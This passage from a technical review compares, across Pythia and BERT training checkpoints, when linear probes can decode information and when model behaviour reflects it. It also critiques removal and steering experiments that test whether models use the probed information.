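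Chen and colleagues computed CKA between ordinary models and those trained with the 3,000-step penalty. The representations diverged during the two transitions and later became more similar again. The penalized models went through the first transition earlier, so comparing the two groups at the same step would pair models at different stages. This difference in timing alone could temporarily lower CKA.

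### The MultiBERTs comparison

Chen and colleagues repeated their measurements on the public MultiBERTs, whose first trained checkpoint is at step 20,000. By then, the attention score had already risen and levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy appeared to have stopped increasing. These results fit the order seen in the new runs, simultaneous changes, and the reverse order equally well.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues retrained five of these runs and saved denser early checkpoints, which could help to establish the order in which probe scores, attention structure and behaviour change. Measuring attention structure and BLiMP accuracy on these checkpoints would let researchers compare all three at the same training steps and see whether BLiMP accuracy rises with the probe scores, mostly before step 10,000, or only later.

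Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs, the attention score had no significant correlation with BLiMP accuracy or with the loss. Chen and colleagues report R² values of −317 and −2,821. A line fitted to the same points by least squares can't have a negative R², so these numbers are not squared correlations and their size has no simple meaning. The lack of a correlation is still informative, but it doesn't contradict the interventions, because all 25 models had developed the attention structure. If grammatical ability depends on having some of that structure, small differences among models that have enough may not matter. With 25 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.40 also would not be significant.

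The comparison also used only the end of training. A better test of timing would be whether the seeds that develop attention structure earlier also improve earlier on BLiMP, but only five of the MultiBERTs have intermediate checkpoints, which is too few for a useful correlation.

### A probe that starts at its ceiling

Xun reports a much longer lag in Pythia. The study covers six model sizes from 160M to 12B and eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. It uses four kinds of task, in which the model has to answer correctly despite, for example, distracting cues or a misleading prior expectation. For each combination of model, checkpoint and task, Xun trained a probe to predict the correct label from the residual stream. The behavioural score is the logit of a designated answer minus the highest logit of any other token. The probe and the behavioural score are both evaluated by AUROC,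 so constant preferences do not explain the difference between them.

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 on the development data at every size and checkpoint, and at least 0.982 on the test data. The output's AUROC developed much later:

| Model | Output AUROC at the start of the curve | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.534 | 0.968 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.569 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.524 | 0.909 |

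The 1B model levelled off near 0.71. The 12B model passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, so its behavioural onset at that threshold lies between steps 64,000 and 143,000. The probe had passed the same threshold by step 1,000, so the lag is at least 63,000 steps, or 132 billion tokens. The spacing of the checkpoints can't explain this lag.

The meaning of the lag is less clear because the checkpoints do not include step 0. If the wording of the prompts revealed the label, the probe might have scored 0.99 on the untrained model too. Its accuracy would then have no onset during training, and the result would show only that the model's output eventually came to reflect something that was always easy to read from the input. Running the same probes on step 0 would show whether this was the case, and the checkpoints between steps 1 and 512 could show when any rise occurred during training.

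A high output score is also harder to achieve than a high probe score, because the probe only separates two labels, while the output score compares the designated answer with the highest-logit token among some 50,000 others. That token can vary from prompt to prompt, which adds noise unrelated to the label. Comparing only the logits of the two possible answers would match the probe more closely.

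Xun also concludes that behaviour develops later in larger models. This conclusion is sensitive to the threshold, because the 6.9B model never reaches 0.9, ending at 0.896, and the 12B model barely reaches it. Xun's preregistered test of whether onset depends on model size was inconclusive (slope 0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.60 to 0.87). By another preregistered measure, about a third of the 191 combinations moved backwards during training. The evidence is solid for the early probe scores and late output scores, but not for an effect of model size.

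### Linking a name to an item

Ravulapalli and Chadha's task avoids labels that can be predicted from individual words. Each prompt lists several pairs of a name and a one-word task, continues with distracting text, and ends with a question such as "The task for" followed by one of the names. The pairs are redrawn for every prompt, so the name alone gives no information about the answer. With six pairs, guessing among the listed tasks is correct 16.7% of the time.

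The results from probes in a fixed middle layer depended strongly on model size. In Pythia-160M and 410M, accuracy stayed flat and ended close to chance. In the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, it rose during training and ended between 65% and 71%. The two smaller models therefore have no probe transition to compare with a behavioural one. Summary results for OLMo 2 also rise in the 1B and 13B models, but the release does not include the code that produced the probes.

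For Pythia-1.4B, the study also reports counts from 400 trials at each of four checkpoints, with the probe layer chosen separately for each checkpoint. Converting the counts to percentages lets us compare when three quantities change in one run.

| Step | Model's answer correct | Probe correct, among the model's errors | Correct task given at least 1/6 probability, among the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
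| 1,000 | 17.5% | 23% | 14% |
| 8,000 | 19.8% | 23% | 15% |
| 32,000 | 23.5% | 51% | 15% |
| 143,000 | 32.0% | 83% | 31% |

The probe's accuracy on the model's errors more than doubled between steps 8,000 and 32,000 (17 and 67 billion tokens). The share of errors on which the model gave the correct task a substantial probability did not rise over that period and doubled only later. Among these studies, this is the clearest sign that behaviour lags behind the probe, because both measurements come from the same trials and the probe starts near chance. However, the model makes different errors at different checkpoints, and the share in the last column depends on a threshold, so it could hide a gradual rise in probability.

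The counts also show whether the probe and the model succeed on the same trials. At step 32,000, the probe was correct on 48% of the errors where the model gave the correct task at least 1/6 probability, and on 52% of the other errors. By the end of training, the figures were 92% and 79%. The decodable information and the model's probabilities thus seem to have become related only late in training, which an average over all trials would not reveal.

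The model's accuracy on its errors is zero by definition, so if only errors are examined, any probe better than chance will appear more accurate than the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore also trained a second decoder on the logits of the 25 candidate tasks and compared it with one trained on the final state. If the state decoder did better, information might be getting lost between the state and the output.

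At the end of training, there was no evidence of such an advantage. On examples the model got wrong, the average losses of the two decoders differed by 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. At step 1,000, the decoder trained on the logits had a much lower loss. So when a probe outperforms the model's top answer, the logits may still contain the information in a form that choosing the highest logit does not use.

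This result is weaker than it first appears, because both decoders performed close to chance. On the late errors, the state decoder was right in 14.0% of cases and the logit decoder in 18.1%, while guessing would give 16.7%. Each had only about 20 training examples per task and was tested on a new prompt wording. Two decoders that perform near chance will look equivalent whatever information their inputs contain. The experiment would be more informative with enough training examples for the state decoder to match the earlier probes.

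### Correlating changes in representation and behaviour

An alternative to dating onsets is to test whether representations change most when behaviour does. It is better to correlate changes in the probe and behavioural scores than to correlate the scores themselves, since any two curves that rise during training will correlate.

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared changes in layers' representations with changes in task performance across checkpoints. They used small GPT-type models with two hidden layers, trained on an artificial language. One model learned to predict the next word, a second to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and a third to do both. Changes in representations and performance were positively associated in all three models. The associations were weaker in the prediction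 model than in the judgment model, where they were strongest in the hidden layers.

These associations suggest that geometry and behaviour are connected, but not necessarily that they change at the same time. Checkpoints that are far apart usually differ more in both respects. If a representation and a performance score each changed at a constant rate for unrelated reasons, the sizes of their changes across all pairs of checkpoints would correlate perfectly. Ruling this out requires comparing pairs that are equally far apart. The stronger association in the judgment model is unsurprising, because its training adjusts the layers specifically to improve the judgments on which its performance is measured. The prediction model is more like a language model in pretraining, though it is far smaller than those in the public suites.

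*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measured how abruptly probe accuracy rises from one layer to the next. In Pythia-410M, the average steepness of this rise went from 39.6 to 66.0 at training step 256, before induction heads form. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. The preregistered hypothesis was that the rise would become steeper when these heads form.

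It is doubtful that this is a real transition. By the paper's formula, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% of its range over a distance of 4.39 divided by the steepness. That distance is 0.11 layers before the change and 0.07 layers after it. Probes measure accuracy only at whole layers, so the data cannot distinguish these distances. The average could have changed because the fitted curve became step-like for a few more tasks.

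### Evidence for coincidence, lag and no relation

The evidence that probe and behavioural transitions are separated by a lag is stronger than the evidence that they coincide exactly, partly because a long lag is easier to establish when checkpoints are widely spaced. The evidence that the two are unrelated comes from comparing finished models or individual trials, so one could still depend on the other during only part of training. The lags below combine the published results with the limits set by checkpoint spacing.

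| Reading | Finding | Lag from internal measure to behaviour | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | In BERT, attention structure and the steep fall in loss begin together | Near zero, for the loss | The loss combines many abilities |
| Coincidence | Yang and colleagues' models change in representation and performance together | Not dated | Both change more over longer gaps |
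| Short lag | In BERT, BLiMP accuracy rises after attention structure | Less than 1.3 billion tokens | Vectors may encode syntax before attention shows it |
| Long lag | In Pythia-12B, output AUROC passes 0.9 long after the probe | At least 132 billion tokens | The prompts may give away the label without training |
| Long lag | In Pythia-1.4B, probes find the correct task before the model gives it more probability | Up to 283 billion tokens | A threshold may hide gradual improvement |
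| No relation | Attention structure and BLiMP accuracy do not correlate across 25 MultiBERTs | Not dated | All the models may have enough of the structure |
| No relation at first | In Pythia-1.4B, the probe and the model's probabilities succeed on different errors until at least step 32,000 | Not dated | The probe layer and the set of errors change between checkpoints |

The short and long lags need not conflict, since they concern different abilities. Agreement and similar patterns occur in nearly every text, so ordinary training gives the model constant practice in using them. The task formats in the two Pythia studies are probably much rarer in the training data. A model could encode the relevant information for general purposes and learn only much later to give it in the required format. Testing the same information in a common and a rare format at the same checkpoints would show how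 much of the lag comes from the format.

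## Testing whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe's success at a checkpoint shows that the model's vectors contain the probed information, but not that the model's output depends on it. To test for dependence, researchers change the information inside the model and measure whether the output changes accordingly. Two preprints from 2026 report such tests across Pythia's checkpoints. Xun found almost no effect at any point in training, while Ravulapalli and Chadha found an effect that was almost absent at first and became large.

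### Why decodable information can go unused

A model may compute a property for one purpose and not use it for another. If later layers multiply the column that encodes grammatical number by zero, a probe on that column can classify number perfectly even though the model's output is the same for singular and plural subjects.

Information can also reach the logits without affecting the answer, as in Ravulapalli and Chadha's model that always answers 0. Its final state *R* equals the correct answer, 0 or 1, and its logits are 0 for answer 0 and *R* − 2 for answer 1. In general, computing the logits from the state and choosing an answer from the logits can lose information about the correct answer but cannot add any. Here, the state and the logits each determine the correct answer, but the model's choice leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the information is lost only when the model picks the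 highest logit.

In the same model, an edit's effect on accuracy depends on its size. Replacing *R* with its average, 0.5, removes the information but leaves accuracy at 50%. Adding 0.5 to *R* changes no answers either, while adding 1.5 makes every answer correct. All three edits change the logit for answer 1. So if an edit doesn't change accuracy, the edit may have been too small, or accuracy may have been too coarse a measure.

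### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed a removal test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and applied it to the last layer of a fully trained BERT model. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it used from every vector, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

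The results below are for hidden words, of which the intact model gets about 57% right.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words right after random removal | Words right after targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 78.3% (13.2%) | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4% (31.8%) | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Names | 90.7% (86.1%) | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
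| Start of a phrase | 85.5% (59.3%) | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% (58.5%) | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| Type of syntactic link | 71.2% (11.4%) | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

A probe detects the start of a phrase about as accurately as the coarse part of speech. But removing phrase starts lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than one point, while removing the coarse part of speech lowers it by 24. High probe accuracy is thus a poor guide to what the last layer uses. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the small effect applies only to the layer they tested. The result for syntactic links is uninformative because the procedure removed 820 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves nothing, and the random control did equally badly.

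That case shows the original method's main weakness, which is that it can remove far more than the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared that method with two more precise ones. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate the groups' average vectors, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents linear prediction of the property. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the original method. This never happened with the two newer methods.

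Removing only the probe's direction has the opposite problem. For a unit vector *ŵ*, this edit replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*. Suppose singular and plural subjects differ in two columns. In one column, their averages lie 2 units on either side of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, they lie 6 units on either side, with a standard deviation of 3. The best probe weights the columns 3 to 1 and is right 99.8% of the time. After this direction is removed, a new probe is still right 96% of the time. Mean projection instead removes the direction that weights the columns 1 to 3, which makes the two averages equal and reduces any linear probe to chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction does not test whether the information is necessary. A removal test should always include a probe refit on the altered vectors.

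In a related test, He and colleagues took Pythia-1B's final vectors from an early checkpoint, step 1,000, and scored the two verb forms with an approximation of the last checkpoint's unembedding matrix, built from a list of learned features. Accuracy on agreement fell from 90.0% to 48.7% when they removed eight features, but was 93.1% when they removed matched random ones. The early vectors and the late matrix therefore share a few directions that matter for agreement. This does not show that the model used those directions at step 1,000, because it had a different unembedding matrix then.

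### Adding a direction

Removal tests whether the output depends on the information. Researchers can also test whether changing the information is enough to change the output. They can use activation patching, which replaces a vector, or part of it, with the corresponding one from another text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes patching as a test of sufficiency. They can also use steering, which adds a chosen direction to the vector and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Any large enough change disturbs a model, so the control is to add a random direction of the same length at the same position and layer.

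The choice of direction matters because the weights that best separate two groups often don't point from one group to the other. In the two-column example, the probe's direction is 53 degrees away from the line between the two groups' averages.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why the mismatch can be much worse. They consider a probe that predicts a continuous value by linear regression. Along each perpendicular direction of variation in the activations, its weight is

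*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*)

where cov is the covariance of the activations with the target, σ² is their variance, *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Even an unrelated direction has a small covariance by chance, with a typical size of σ/√*n* if the target has a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about 1/(σ√*n*), which grows as the variance shrinks. With 8,000 examples, a direction with σ = 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1, a hundred times the weight of an equally irrelevant direction with σ = 1. Setting λ to 10,000 reduces it to about 0.0001.

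The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B by having it complete people's years of birth. They replaced one person's component along the probe direction with another person's and compared the predicted decade with the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 without a penalty, the same as with no edit. With the best penalty it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained to change the output. They chose that penalty by its effect on the output, so 7.1 may be slightly optimistic. Their theory doesn't cover the logistic probes that both checkpoint studies used.

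Other experiments have found the same mismatch. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), steering along probe directions had no effect. Those directions were nearly orthogonal to the ones along which activations varied with the target, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.06. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large influence on later computation. This improved steering by a median of 17% to 118% across four models, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. If steering along raw probe weights fails, the model may still use the property along another direction.

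### Steering across checkpoints

Xun steered six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each, using the two-class probes whose accuracy was almost perfect from step 1,000. Each edit added the probe's unit-length direction to the residual stream. Xun measured how much the edit changed the margin of the designated answer's logit over the highest other logit, and expressed this change as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differed from the average effect of random directions.

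The z-score was between −2 and 2 in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, so there was no detectable effect in those. It was below −2 in four, meaning that the push towards the answer made the answer less likely: Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B at step 2,000, and Pythia-2.8B at steps 1,000 and 2,000. It was above 2 only for Pythia-12B at step 8,000 (2.49), and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

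Chance would put about two of 48 z-scores outside this range, so the single positive result is unremarkable. All 12 z-scores at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, with an average of −1.4. This early effect is unlikely to be noise, although the scores are not fully independent because each model contributes two. From step 16,000 onwards, the average is +0.3, which chance could easily produce.

The same internal edit can have opposite effects at different points in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gave OLMo-1B sentences in which one of two names appears twice and the model should complete the sentence with the other. The study replaced the activations at the repeated name in layers 4 to 7 with activations from a sentence without the repetition. After 4 billion tokens of training, this raised the correct name's logit relative to the wrong name's by 0.04. In the finished model,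 the same replacement lowered it by 5.1. The early effect is tiny, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B on their task of recalling which of six listed items belongs to a name. On trials the model had got wrong, they added a vector to the activation at the last token. The vector pointed from the model's answer towards a target answer and was half as long as the activation. The target was either the correct answer or the one a probe had decoded, and the control was a random direction. They counted an error as repaired if the model then answered correctly.

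| Model and step | Errors | Repaired, towards the correct answer | Repaired, towards the probe's answer | Repaired, random direction | Xun's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) | Not tested |
| 1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) | Not tested |
| 1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) | Not tested |
| 6.9B, 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) | −1.88 |
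| 6.9B, 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) | +0.80 |
| 6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) | +0.45 |

The repair rates leave out answers that were already correct. Steering towards the probe's answer makes these wrong whenever the probe disagrees with the model. At step 8,000, steering lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy over all trials from 25.5% to 23.8%, whereas at the end of training it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

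A high repair rate is good evidence that the direction controls the answer, but weaker evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds. Pushing a vector towards the word "repair" may make the model say "repair" whether or not it has stored which name the word belongs to. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), an earlier study by largely the same researchers, gives an extreme example. To check their code, they added the difference between two answers' rows of the unembedding matrix at the last block, which repaired at least 99% of errors in all eight models they tested. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that their edits don't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction. A removal test would address this more directly, but neither checkpoint study reports one.

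### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies overlap on Pythia-6.9B at steps 1,000, 8,000 and 143,000, so the model and the amount of training can't explain the difference.

The most obvious difference is the length of the edit. If an activation has a length of 40, an edit of half its length is 20 times as long as a unit edit. Xun reports no effect at other strengths in the null cases, but doesn't list those strengths, so readers can't tell whether any came close to half the activation's length. Length may not be the whole explanation. Xun's largest effect at unit length was 0.016 logits. If effects grew in proportion to length, an edit 20 times as long would change the margin by about 0.3 logits, while the median gap on Pythia-1.4B's late errors in the recall task was 1.6. But effects need not be proportional, and how they vary with length below half the activation's length is unknown.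 Apart from the standard edit, Ravulapalli and colleagues report only longer ones, which did little more on Pythia-1.4B.

The directions themselves may differ more than their lengths. In Pythia-12B, the activations' component along Xun's probe direction had a typical size of 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end of training, so a unit edit was about 26 times the typical component early on and about half of it at the end. The activations hardly varied along this direction early in training, as one would expect if the probe had put its weight on low-variance directions, as in Emneby and colleagues' account.

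Using probe weights doesn't always cause this problem. On Pythia-1.4B at the end of training, directions built from average vectors for each answer repaired 67% of errors in the study by Ravulapalli and colleagues, and directions built from probe weights repaired 64% in the later study. The choice of task may therefore matter more than how the directions are built. Xun's probe separates the same two labels in every prompt and may rely on some feature of the wording that the model doesn't use to choose its answer. In the recall task, each direction corresponds to a particular answer word, and a push along it may raise that word's logit almost directly.

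One could check this with little compute by passing each direction through the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix and measuring how much the result favours the target word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that this measure correlated with the strength of steering at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

The experiment that would decide between these explanations needs no training. Researchers would run both tasks on Pythia-6.9B at the three shared checkpoints, using the same layer throughout. For each task, they would build directions from probe weights and from group averages, and apply them at lengths from 1 to half the activation's length. They would record every logit and use random directions and pushes towards a wrong answer as controls.

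- If length is the cause, Xun's directions should start to work when they are longer.
- If the way of building the direction is the cause, group averages should work on Xun's tasks where probe weights of the same length fail.
- If the task is the cause, no direction or length should work on Xun's tasks, while most should work on the recall task.

### A better target or a more responsive model

Steering towards the probe's answer can fix more errors later in training because the probe picks the correct answer more often, or because the model responds more strongly to the same kind of steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha can't separate these causes because their saved files contain totals but don't record each trial's target and result.

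The totals still give a minimum for how many of the model's errors the probe also got wrong. The two kinds of steering are identical when the probe's answer is correct, so their results can differ only on errors where the probe is wrong. At step 8,000, steering Pythia-1.4B towards the correct answer repaired 183 more errors than steering it towards the probe's answer, so the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298 errors, or 61%. At the end of training, the minimum is 67 of 271, or 25%.

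The probe's accuracy on a separate set of errors gives a rough estimate of how often steering towards its answer should repair an error. That accuracy was 23% at steps 1,000 and 8,000 and 83% at the end. If a correct target works as often as it does over all errors and a wrong one never works, steering towards the probe's answer should repair 0.6%, 18% and 74% of errors at the three checkpoints. The actual rates were 1%, 19% and 64%. This suggests that the response to steering changed mostly before step 8,000 and the quality of the target mostly after it. The estimate is least reliable for the last checkpoint, because 83% accuracy implies that the probe is wrong 17% of the time, which is below the 25% minimum. The same split doesn't appear in Pythia-6.9B, where steering towards the correct answer improved greatly in both intervals.

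Ravulapalli and Chadha built the direction towards the correct answer from the weights of a probe trained at the same checkpoint, and they chose the layer separately for each checkpoint. A better-fitted direction or a better layer would raise the repair rate even if the model itself had not become more responsive to steering. Patching in activations from prompts that the model answers correctly, at a fixed layer, would avoid the need for a fitted direction.

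He and colleagues have other evidence that the output side of a model develops early in training. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, their probe for subject number was already close to its ceiling, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. They also found that combining Pythia-1B's final vectors from step 256 with its unembedding matrix from step 1,000 lowered the loss on ordinary text by 1.5. In small models trained from scratch, they varied only the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. The gap between a probe and the output on a simple word-frequency task closed by step 2,048 with the lowest rate, and by step 1,024 in the other runs. Changing the learning rate also affected the vectors, and each setting had only one run.

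Both steering preprints also rely on one training run per model size. Ravulapalli and colleagues used repeated seeds to redraw the test trials and change how they are split, which doesn't measure variation between training runs. In their second implementation, which uses separate analysis code, steering repaired 25% to 59% of errors in four finished Pythia models but at most 19% in four small models from other families. The data behind the checkpoint counts are not yet public. Xun repeated the steering test on OLMo-2 and again found no detectable effect, but tested only two model sizes, which counts as weak evidence under the study's own rules. Neither preprint reports a replication by another group.

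Researchers could repeat Xun's experiment across ten seeds at 160M and 410M parameters with the *PolyPythias* checkpoints. The probe's accuracy on the recall task stays near chance in the smaller models, so that task would need either an easier version or new training runs of models with at least about a billion parameters.
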